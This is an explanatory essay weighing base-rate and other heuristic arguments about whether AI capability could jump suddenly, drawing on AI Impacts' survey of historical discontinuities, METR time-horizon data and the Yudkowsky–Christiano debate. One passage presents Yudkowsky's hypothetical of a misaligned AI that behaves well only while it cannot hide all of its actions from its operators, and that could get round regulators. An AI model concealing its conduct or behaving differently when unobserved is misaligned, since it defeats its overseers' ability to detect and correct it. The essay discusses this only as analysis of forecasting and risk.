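# Can heuristic arguments rule out sudden jumps in AI capability?

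## What counts as a sudden jump, and what a heuristic argument claims

Forecasters disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will improve gradually or in a sudden jump. Gradualists expect capability to grow without large jumps on the metrics that people work to improve, even if the growth becomes very fast. Others think a large jump is likely, or at least too likely to dismiss, around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Many of the best-known reasons for doubting a jump are heuristic, meaning that they rely on how technologies usually develop rather than on a detailed account of how AI will develop.

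Whether AI progress is steady or sudden affects how much warning people would get and whether one developer could pull far ahead of everyone else. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) contrasts the two cases in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. If AI improved steadily, it would be obvious that something enormous was happening before it became dangerous, and there would be time to test systems slightly below human level and involve governments. But no single actor would control the outcome, which would emerge from ordinary political and economic competition. A sudden jump would come with little warning, so safety methods would have to be developed beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever built the first such system would control what happened next.

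*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists two outcomes that arguably require a large jump: one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and a single decisive deployment event. How much effort to spend preparing for either outcome therefore depends on how likely a jump is.

### Measuring a jump

"Sudden" means little until someone attaches a number to it. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* supplies one: the years of past progress that a new development delivers at once, less the years that actually went by. For a trend that rises in a straight line,

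size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed.

Suppose a technology stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new version reaches 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so this is a jump of 95 years. If the technology had been rising by 20 units a year, the same gain would have taken 10 years, and the jump would be only 5 years. The formula measures how early something arrived, so a modest improvement in a slow-moving field can score higher than a huge one in a fast-moving field.

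AI Impacts devised the method for a survey of past technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a jump a "discontinuity" and classes it as moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of earlier progress and large if it is worth at least 100. The 95-year example is therefore moderate, just short of large. A jump also counts as robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough to put the new point well outside any plausible continuation of it. When the earlier data are sparse or noisy, a jump can equal many years of progress without being surprising.

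The formula subtracts the years elapsed, so progress that stalls for a century and then catches up all at once does not count as a jump. The result also depends on which trend the researchers choose. AI Impacts assumed a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly followed another shape, and required at least two earlier points to define a trend. The researchers kept the old trend after a single jump, but accepted that a faster one had begun if there were two in a row.

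A jump can look much smaller when a different curve is fitted to past progress. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century British steamship, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) estimates that it was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. She had no record of ships in general, so she used Royal Navy warships as a proxy. But their sizes fit a hyperbola better, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

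### Four claims that people run together

The event just described, in which the metric lands far above its trend line, is a jump in level. People often mean something else when they say AI will or won't take off suddenly.

People who speak of a sudden jump may mean a sharp change in growth rate. Land speed records rose by about 1.8 miles per hour each year until the first jet-propelled cars appeared, and by 164 miles per hour each year afterwards. But AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress when it compared the records with a linear trend across the whole series, because the new records came too close together for any one to stand far above the average. Splitting the series into several shorter trends gives four moderate jumps, the largest of 25 years. Grace found that sharp changes in growth rate and jumps in level often coincide, which is one reason people confuse them,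 but a forecaster can expect one without the other.

Or they may mean growth that is fast but continuous. The standard example is a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. Each step is only a little quicker than the last, so AI Impacts does not strictly count the process as a discontinuity, though it grants that people living through it might find the difference hard to see.

World output now doubles about every 25 years. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and the best-known gradualist of recent years, predicted that it would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He calls takeoff "slow" if this happens and "fast" if the one-year doubling comes first. In the estimates that AI Impacts examined, world output sometimes doubled over one period without first doubling over a period four times as long, but only before 3000 BC.

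A takeoff that counts as "slow" can still be fast, as in a simple model from the discussion under the forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose AI substitutes perfectly for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The total first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, taking the total from 2 units to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1% of human output. Over those four years the total rose from just above 1 unit to 2, and a little ordinary human growth is enough to complete the doubling. This scenario barely passes Christiano's test, and in it AI goes from about 1% of the economy to three quarters of it in five years.

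The terms "slow" and "fast" takeoff cause confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow takeoff" for a transition lasting decades or centuries, and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days. A 2024 post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, says readers predictably take "slow" to mean "a long way off", and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

The remaining case is a metric that rises from zero. On the first day of production, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from none to one. The earlier rate was zero, so by the formula, this was infinitely many years of progress. Every new product does the same on some metric, and AI Impacts treats these cases separately. The group doubts that AGI could do this on a metric that matters, because an important new ability should also move some broader metric with a history. If an AI had a new trait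 powerful enough to revolutionize the economy, the change should appear in the ability to turn resources into profit, which people have been improving for a very long time.

### One event, several metrics

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, which worked for about a month in 1858, was one of the largest jumps AI Impacts found, equal to 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean. But the cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, and Grace estimates that a ship would have been quicker for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

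Elsewhere in the survey, too, whether something counts as a jump depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were some 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts could not establish that they made explosive power any cheaper. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of trend for the tallest structures ever built, but 54 years ahead for the tallest structures then standing. The Washington Monument, completed five years earlier, was a large jump on the first of these height measures but not a notable one on the second.

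Anyone free to choose the metric can find one that jumps. AI Impacts gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries to one street, which jump when a household there discovers which shop sells it cheapest. Gradualists therefore limit their claim to metrics that people are trying to improve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent defender of the jump view, objects that progress can look smooth in hindsight, once someone knows what to plot, even if it looked smooth to no one at the time. Alexander illustrates the objection with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. The rate of growth is the same in both years, but in the second the AI crosses a level at which it can do things that matter. This is a threshold effect, a large change in outcome from a modest change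 in an underlying quantity. A gradualist could therefore be right about the IQ curve but wrong about how much warning people would get.

### The debate

The modern argument dates from 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected an AI revolution like the agricultural and industrial ones, in which many inventions build on one another over decades or longer and no single moment stands out. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human-like to far beyond human in a few hours to a few years. Hanson also thought that the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, which Alexander thinks has made Hanson's version of gradualism less relevant.

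Christiano restated the gradualist case in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. That year, AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for expecting a jump near AGI and found none convincing, but described the question as open.

The two camps debated in 2021, in chatroom conversations hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment organization where Yudkowsky works. Yudkowsky criticized Christiano's essay passage by passage in mid-September, the two then debated it live, and they kept returning to the subject until late November. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano held that developers essentially had AGI technology already, in systems such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and only needed to scale it up over the coming decades, with effects that would grow gradually and predictably. Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build AGI. He thought the discovery would probably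 come as a surprise and lead very quickly to systems able to save or destroy the world.

Both sides of this debate expect AI to change the world enormously. Christiano's forecast includes a year in which the world economy doubles. They disagree mostly about what comes before that year, and in particular about whether weaker AI will already have changed the world by then.

### What a heuristic argument can conclude

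A heuristic argument relies on general patterns, base rates or analogy, without a detailed model of its subject. A base rate is how often something happens in a class of past cases, called the reference class, and is used as a starting probability for a new case. AI Impacts begins its review with a base rate. It asks how likely a large jump would be for someone "with no particular knowledge of AGI as a technology", and answers from the record of other technologies that the chance is quite low. It then considers reasons why AGI might be special. Christiano's expectation that a slightly worse version of any invention will come first is also a heuristic, but it doesn't rely on counting past cases.

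Such arguments are attractive because they can be made before anyone understands the technology. Their weak point is the choice of reference class. AGI could be compared to the Industrial Revolution, which took generations, or to the atomic bomb, which went from impossible to destroying a city in a day. Alexander borrows the phrase "reference class tennis" for trading such comparisons, and criticizes both sides for it. Yudkowsky says he prefers to drop the analogies and reason about how intelligence improves when it is applied to itself, though he still cites the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

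People also state the gradualist conclusion at very different strengths. They may say that a jump cannot happen, that it is very unlikely, or only that it is not the default. The last claim is much the weakest. It means that anyone who predicts a jump needs to give a specific reason, and it allows that the reason may be good. Only the first claim would rule jumps out, and no base rate can establish it, since even an unbroken record of smooth progress supports no more than a low probability of a jump in the next case. The probability also depends on which jump the speaker means, because a jump somewhere in the history of AI must be at least as likely as a jump at the particular point where machines reach human level.

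The leading gradualists make the weaker claims. AI Impacts calls the arguments for a special exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so". Christiano, as Alexander reports, gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, which is much higher than "very unlikely" would suggest. However, that figure is for the doubling test, which concerns the growth of the world economy, not a jump of some number of years on a measure of AI performance. In the discussion under *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano later raised it to between 40% and 50%, but placed nearly all of that probability on worlds close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. Christiano's estimate for much more abrupt scenarios, of the sort Rob Bensinger of MIRI had discussed as "teleportation", had fallen below 10%.

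## The argument from how rarely past technologies jumped

The simplest argument against a jump in AI uses only the history of other technologies:

1. Large jumps are rare across technologies.
2. AI is a technology.
3. Nothing known about AI sets it apart from other technologies in this respect.
4. So a large jump in AI is unlikely.

People often reason this way. A traveller who knows only that few flights crash concludes that the next one will probably land safely, but should reconsider after seeing an engine on fire. The third premise amounts to the claim that there is no comparable reason to expect a jump in AI capability.

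In its 2018 review, AI Impacts called the base rate of large jumps "extremely low", although it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years of progress and was still searching for others. The survey it completed two years later allows a much better test of the claim that jumps are rare.

### What AI Impacts counted

AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. It collected them by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. It dropped many suggestions because nobody could find usable data. That left 38 trends in 21 areas, including bridge spans, book production and deaths from syphilis.

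AI Impacts found at least one jump worth ten or more years of progress in 20 of the 38 trends. It found 88 such jumps, 39 of them worth at least a century, but most came in trends too patchy for the jump to be surprising. Only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events account for all 14, since one event can show up on several metrics.

| Event | Metric | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
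| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying people or weapons across the Atlantic | 351 (for weapons) |
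| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

An invention's fame is a poor guide to whether it produced a sudden jump. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in syphilis deaths, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin caused at most a moderate jump in the amount of cotton a worker could clean. The Paris Gun did produce a jump, though it was an inaccurate German weapon of the First World War with a small payload, built mainly to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

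The count surprised Grace, who concluded that jumps were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". She had thought there were few good examples because they were hard to find, but the team then came across many in places where it wasn't especially looking.

### Turning the count into a probability

AI Impacts found that large robust jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.001 per trend per year. They made up 1.4% of new data points, which were usually new records, and accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

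AI Impacts' rates can be used to calculate the chance of a large robust jump over a longer period, though AI Impacts did not do this. If every year, or every new record, has the same chance p of such a jump, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one in n years or records is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Exposure | Chance each time | Chance of at least one large robust jump |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of one trend | 0.1% | About 1% |
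| Ten new records | 1.4% | About 13% |
| Fifty new records | 1.4% | About 51% |

The same survey supports two different estimates of the chance of a jump in the next decade. A jump is very unlikely if the reader counts by years, but as likely as not if the reader counts by records and the field sets five a year.

The choice matters for AI because new systems set records so often. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, tracks their "time horizon", which is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs for it, that an AI completes half the time. Under its original method, METR measured 33 models released between 2019 and November 2025, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) counts 17 of them as state of the art. Counting seven years of exposure gives a 0.7% chance of a jump, while counting 17 records gives 21%.

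Neither unit suits AI very well. Counting by years probably underestimates the chance of a jump, since the record includes long stretches when few people were working on anything relevant. When AI Impacts pooled the years from all its trends instead of averaging the trends' rates, the figure fell from 0.1% a year to about 0.02%. The group warns that thousands of early years with poor data heavily influence this lower figure.

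Counting by records probably makes the chance too high. In the older trends, data points were often decades apart, which let a lot of progress appear at once. AI developers release models every few months, so each new record covers a smaller part of the total rise. Assuming that jumps are independent also raises the estimate, because they cluster. Four of the ten events come from trends in crossing the Atlantic. If jumps are concentrated in a few trends, more trends have none for the same average rate, so the chance of at least one in any given trend is lower than the formula implies.

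The 14% figure does not require choosing a unit. Grace reads it as the chance that a given level of progress arrives in a large robust jump. If a metric behaves like the average trend in the survey, there is about one chance in seven that a jump will carry it past the level of human performance. This is closer to what people usually want to know about AGI than the chance of a jump somewhere along the way, because it concerns one particular level.

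An average of 14% is hard to describe as "extremely low", though AI Impacts kept that phrase when it last updated its argument in May 2020, a month after publishing the survey results. Large robust jumps contributed nothing in 26 of the 38 trends and an average of 38% of progress in the other 12. The 14% figure would be of little use to a forecaster who knew which group AI belonged to.

### Trends chosen because they looked likely to jump

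All these rates come from trends that the researchers picked because they expected to find jumps there. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

How loose is unclear. Grace thinks the team's deliberate efforts to seek out jumps "just weren't very effective", which would make the sample more like a set of ordinary trends than its design suggests. But 16 of the 38 trends measured what AI Impacts calls product features, which are desirable qualities, such as a ship's size, that aren't the main point of the product. These averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more per trend, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Grace takes the large number of product features as some evidence that the selection worked, though she adds that they may just be easier to measure.

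The same split gives gradualists a better argument than the overall average does, because their claim concerns only metrics that people are working to improve. AI Impacts classed six trends as measures of how well a product does its main job, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day, and found no large jump in any of them. It also found no jumps of any size in three measures of overall value. Neither of the survey's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, jumped by as much as ten years. But these samples are small. If one in five performance measures contained a large jump, a sample of six would still miss them all about a quarter of the time.

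Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had suggested cases to AI Impacts, tried to estimate a base rate without this selection bias. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, and judged each one, mostly after reading its Wikipedia entry. He thought 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

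Sempere then supposed that a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test for large, robust jumps. That leaves 4 technologies in 50, which he rounded up to roughly 10%. The one-third figure is a guess, but it has some support, since AI Impacts had investigated eight of the technologies on his list and found large, robust jumps in three.

Sempere estimated a yearly rate by counting years from 1750, or from the beginning of the technology if that came later. Excluding printing, the big jumps took 88 years on average, so he put the chance at about 1% a year for a technology that jumps at some point. Multiplying this by the 10% of technologies that do so gives 0.1% a year for technologies in general, the same as AI Impacts' average. The agreement is partly luck, because counting from the first mention of each technology raises the average wait to 1,055 years and lowers Sempere's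 yearly rate by a factor of twelve.

The premise that AI is a technology is also hard to apply to Sempere's list, because its entries range from ones as broad as robotics to ones as narrow as condoms. AI could count as one technology or as a field containing dozens. A field has more places where a jump could happen, but a jump in one of them moves the whole field less. When Sempere divided his list into broad and narrow entries, 24% of each group had big jumps, so on this evidence AI's breadth is no reason to raise or lower the estimate.

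For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large robust jump from about 10% to something like 30%, partly because he thought GPT-3 might already have been a jump for language models. He said he had not made this adjustment in a principled way. His rough judgement about AI therefore affected his estimate more than his careful counting did, even though he takes base rates seriously.

### How early was the *Great Eastern*?

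The number of jumps in the survey also depends on which curve the researchers fitted to past progress. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Both figures come from comparing it with warships. This seems reasonable because, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019), the largest ship three years before the *Great Eastern* was only slightly bigger than the largest warship.

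The lower figures don't quite refute the higher one. The hyperbola for cargo capacity rises to infinity in about 1869, 11 years after the launch. On that curve, shipbuilders would have built ships of every size by 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years early. If Brunel had built a ship ten times larger, the jump would still have been 11 years.

Fitting a hyperbola instead of an exponential trend removes all the moderate jumps in the Navy's records, eleven in capacity and six in weight. But the hyperbola failed almost at once as a forecast. It implied that ships would become infinitely large, whereas on many measures more than forty years passed before anyone built one bigger than the *Great Eastern*.

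In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere measures the same jump by counting the years until a later ship was longer. The *Great Eastern* was 211 metres long, not quite twice the length of its predecessors, and no ship exceeded that until 1899, so by this method it was 41 years early. This forward-looking measure needs no fitted curve, but it can't yet show whether an AI system released last week is a jump. A long gap can also reflect lack of demand rather than technical difficulty. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years before its owners sold it, so rivals had little reason to match it.

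The choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of curve. Sempere also looked at the record time for travelling around the world. The improvement in 1870, when travellers could combine ocean liners and trains, equalled 740 years of progress measured in days and 1,986 years measured in the logarithm of days. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 equalled one year of progress in days and 27.5 years in the logarithm, so it was a moderate jump on the logarithmic scale but no jump on the other.

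The shape of the curve is less open to dispute for METR's time horizon. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fits the time horizons of models released from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But the trend is so steep that measuring jumps in years gives strange results.

### A century of progress on a fast trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a century of progress is about 171 doublings, which would multiply the time horizon by a 52-digit number. No software task could be that long, so a large jump in AI Impacts' sense is impossible on this metric.

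Even a moderate jump, which requires ten years of progress at once, is close to impossible. That is about 17 doublings, which would make the tasks AI can do roughly 145,000 times longer. A model that could do one-hour tasks would have to be followed directly by one that could do tasks requiring about seventy years of full-time work. A thousandfold increase would take AI from an hour's work to about six months' work in a single release, but AI Impacts would not list it even as a moderate jump, because it equals less than six years of progress.

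Slow trends have the opposite problem, because a modest improvement can count as a jump of many years. Before nuclear weapons, explosives took about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. That is two doublings, so a new explosive twice as powerful as the last would have been about five centuries ahead of the trend.

This is a serious weakness in the argument. AI is almost certainly unlikely to make a 100-year jump on a metric like the time horizon, but that offers very little reassurance, because nearly everything that defenders of the jump view worry about could happen without one. It would be more useful to know how often technologies improve tenfold or a thousandfold in one step, which can't be read from AI Impacts' rates because they measure jumps in years of progress. The mismatch has also been growing. METR put the doubling time at 131 days for models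 released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, and at the 89-day rate a century of progress is about 410 doublings.

Counting in multiples would also cause problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's time horizon could rise from 2 minutes to 30 with only a slight improvement in underlying ability, yet this rise would count as about 27 months of progress if horizons double every seven months.

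METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. A jump among the strongest models could be hard to tell from measurement error.

### Jumps that begin a faster trend

By Grace's count, 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of those 15, a sharp change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for instance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

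Some of the overlap probably comes from the two-in-a-row rule for recognizing a faster trend. Until there is a second jump, AI Impacts compares new results with the old, slower trend, so they can easily register as jumps. The Egyptian pyramids seem to be an example. The height of the tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13. The Pyramid of Djoser then reached 62.5 metres, and within about a century a series of five record-breaking pyramids had reached 146.5. Grace regards the change in growth rate as more basic and the jump as just the start of it.

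If the main worry is that AI progress will speed up and stay fast, the better base rate may be the share of trends that changed pace, which was 15 of 38, or about 39%. The same caution applies about how AI Impacts chose the trends. Grace also infers that anyone who has just seen a jump should think further fast progress much more likely than before. But the faster pace does not always last. After the pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

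### Whether AI is an exception

The remaining premise is that nothing known about AI sets it apart from past technologies. AI Impacts replied to eleven proposed reasons for thinking that something does, and several of its replies again relied on the rarity of jumps.

One proposed reason to expect a jump is that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, so whoever finds it gets most of the benefit at once. AI Impacts replies that society has invented many simple things before, yet jumps have been rare. Another proposed reason is that a machine must reach a minimum standard at every part of a job before it can replace a person. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for all conditions, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when the cars become common. AI Impacts replies that one type of system often replaces another,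 so large jumps would be more common if replacement usually caused them.

These are fair replies, but they are only as strong as the evidence that jumps are rare. AI Impacts wrote them when it had verified about five jumps. By 2020 it had identified fifteen events that caused robust jumps, ten large and five moderate. A higher base rate weakens the argument directly and also makes the proposed exceptions harder to dismiss.

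AI Impacts said the single-idea argument would be compelling given both a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple and evidence that very simple innovations tend to cause jumps. Its survey did not sort inventions by simplicity. Grace's list of the team's unanswered questions includes a closely related one, whether jumps come more from new insights than from steady work on known methods.

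Some people expect a sudden change because a developer who has built one AGI could quickly run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts points out that any software can be copied quickly, and that a new audio player causes no upheaval because the machines it spreads to already have a slightly worse one. This reply would hold even if jumps were common in other fields, provided that a slightly worse AI comes first.

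## Arguments from weaker precursors, competition and feedback loops

Whether AI arrives gradually depends on whether a slightly worse AI comes first, and on how much that AI can do. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, answers both questions with an argument that could apply to almost any technology:

1. It is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first.
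2. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would have nearly as much impact.
3. So a slightly smaller impact will come before any very large one.

An even worse version must have come before the slightly worse one, so repeating the argument implies gradual progress. Christiano thinks this reasoning has an excellent historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, and he applies it to several proposed causes of a jump. He argues that if AGI will improve itself, a worse AGI will already have been doing so more slowly, and that if developers could get a jump by scaling up a trained model, somebody will have scaled up a worse model first.

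### What 95% of a design is worth

Yudkowsky accepts that precursors nearly always exist, but not that they must have nearly the same effect. In the 2021 debate he objected that the second premise conflates a technology with its capabilities and its impact on the world. An AI with 19 of the 20 insights needed for AGI need not have 95% of AGI's ability, and an AI with 95% of the ability need not have even 10% of the impact. He pointed out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

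He also explained why a small shortfall might matter so much for AI. Regulation can make moderate improvements nearly worthless. If approving a vaccine takes years, it hardly matters whether an AI designs it in an hour or a day, but an AI that could get round the regulators would matter a lot. Similarly, an AI that did not share its operators' aims, and could hide only 95% of what it was doing, would have good reason to behave well, because they would catch it otherwise. A slight improvement in its ability to hide could change its behaviour completely, because once it could hide everything, it would be free to act.

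Gradualists reply that they claim continuity only for metrics that many people are working to improve. Christiano applies this to the gap between chimpanzees and humans, arguing that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers will select for usefulness at every stage. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to explain his view in the debate, applied it to aircraft, saying that the Wright brothers' first flight was a jump in height flown but not in the cost of travelling a mile. On this view, a technology becomes important gradually if developers build the first version while it is still nearly useless and then keep improving it.

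This reply narrows the second premise, which makes it more plausible. A company that sells AI services has a strong incentive to release the version with 95% of the ability, and customers will pay for it. But developers are not trying to make AI better at deceiving them, so the narrower premise doesn't cover that ability. The argument is therefore stronger as a forecast of economic value than as a forecast of danger.

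The argument also lacks a timescale. Yudkowsky grants that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it, but the gap might be a month. Christiano's own doubling test requires weaker AI to transform the economy over several years. The two premises don't establish that timescale, so it has to come from separate estimates of how fast AI improves and how fast businesses adopt it.

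The first premise is close to a truism, because historians can nearly always find an earlier and poorer prototype. The second is an empirical claim, and it would be hard to defend if products in large, well-funded industries often turned out to be worth many times as much as the best rival from a year or two before. Christiano named some AI results that would count against his view, including a laboratory demonstration worth about ten times what the developer had spent on research, and an AI that could fully replace programmers while investment in improving it was still small.

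### Effort rises to meet the prize

AI Impacts uses a hypothetical example to argue that a metric should behave more smoothly when people are working on it. Suppose that guns fire at 100 metres a second and that a little extra speed is usually worth only a little, but that a gun becomes a hundred times more useful just above 500 metres a second. Manufacturers who know this will work on the faster gun until they have brought its production cost down to just under a hundred times that of the ordinary gun. If it ends up costing 95 times as much, usefulness for the money rises by about 5%, not a hundredfold.

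AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it. Nuclear weapons seem to fit the argument, since they were a huge jump in explosive power for their weight but not clearly in value for money.

In this example, only value for money improves smoothly, and the speed of guns may still jump. That is much less reassuring when the product is dangerous. A developer that spent a hundred billion dollars on the first superhuman AI might earn an ordinary return while everyone else faced a machine far more capable than any before it. The argument also assumes that manufacturers can anticipate the payoff and that spending more will produce the progress they want. Yudkowsky doubts the second assumption, because adding people to a core research team often stops helping once it has about fifty members.

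Christiano relies more on the size of a field. Making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and more people do that work when the rewards are larger. A group that is big compared with everyone who has tried before can make giant improvements, which is why a large laboratory can transform a problem that only hobbyists and small teams had worked on. He expects such leaps to become rarer as spending grows. He also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on a field jumped, for instance from $100 billion over its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year.

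AI is no longer a neglected field. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that leading AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. On Christiano's reasoning, this should make it harder for a small team to leap ahead than it was in 2021.

### Thousands of contributors

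Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the 2021 discussion, argued that progress is also smoother when more people contribute to it. With thousands or millions of people at work, strokes of luck tend to average out. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of n independent contributions, each of which varies by about as much as its average size. The total then varies by about 1/√n of its size, which is 10% for a hundred contributions and 1% for ten thousand.

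This averaging fails if a single idea can be worth as much as all the others put together. Shulman thinks the history of technology, including computer science, shows that ideas are seldom so unequal. He expects AI to speed up its own development, perhaps enormously, but doubts that a huge algorithmic leap with no weaker predecessors will happen to arrive just as that speedup begins. Both the leap and its timing would be unlikely, so a forecaster who predicts both should assign the combination a much lower probability.

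How much lower the chance is depends on what sets the pace of discovery. As an illustration, if such leaps come about once every fifty years and the critical period lasts two years, the chance that one falls within the period is about 4%. But if leaps depend on the amount of research done, and AI has made research ten times faster, those two years contain twenty years' worth of research and the chance is about 33%. And if the leap is what first enables AI to improve itself, as it might be on Yudkowsky's view, it is no coincidence that the leap falls within the critical period.

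Shulman accepts that AI is somewhat more likely to pass a given milestone during a burst of unusually easy progress, such as the one after researchers began running neural networks on graphics chips. He still expects AI to pass most milestones at other times.

Bensinger objected that competition cannot reveal what nobody has discovered. Even in a perfectly efficient market, people can be surprised by a physical fact, such as how easy it is to build a nuclear weapon once someone knows how. There may or may not be an algorithm, quite unlike today's, that could do science at a human level without enormous computing power. Bensinger did not see how the lengths of bridges bear on whether such an algorithm exists. He compared relying on such evidence to worrying that most shops don't sell books after already walking into a bookshop.

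Rohin Shah, another participant, defended the inference. He argued that if new discoveries rarely have immediate, enormous effects in many fields, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows it, and the pattern should hold until something suggests otherwise. Shah would start with around a 5% chance of such an effect and raise it for a technology that relied on entirely new physics, as nuclear weapons did. He saw nothing comparable in AI. Bensinger accepted that the form of argument was valid but doubted that it was strong enough to make a sudden leap absurd. Their disagreement depends on whether general intelligence works on different principles from present neural networks, and a survey of other industries cannot settle that question.

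The averaging argument can be tested within AI, however, because it implies that no small group will find an idea worth a large share of everyone else's work. Christiano quantified this in 2021, saying he would be very surprised if, within a few years, one clever innovation helped as much as quadrupling spending on computing.

The transformer, the design behind modern language models, had already exceeded that. As Christiano read the paper that introduced it, the transformer cut the computing needed for a given quality of translation about a hundredfold from English to German and about tenfold from English to French. He conceded that this was evidence against his view, but expected such gains to shrink as the field grew. He said it would count significantly against his view if a rival laboratory matched the best machine translation with a tenth of the computing in the following year.

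### Why feedback loops usually fizzle

Shulman assumes that AI will speed up AI research. AI Impacts is more doubtful. It argues that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast enough and far enough to dominate events. Better computer chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips, but this has not led to explosive progress in chip design. So the mere possibility that AI could help build better AI is only a weak reason to expect an explosion.

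This is a weaker base rate than the one for jumps, because AI Impacts did not count feedback loops and gave no figure for "very rarely". The group said it would change its mind if it saw a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or quantitative models that implied very fast growth. It knew of no such reason in 2018. Both sceptics and believers have done much more work on the question since.

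The philosopher Thorstad (2024) makes the most detailed sceptical case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which disputes the claim that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of fast growth is not enough. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected instead that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

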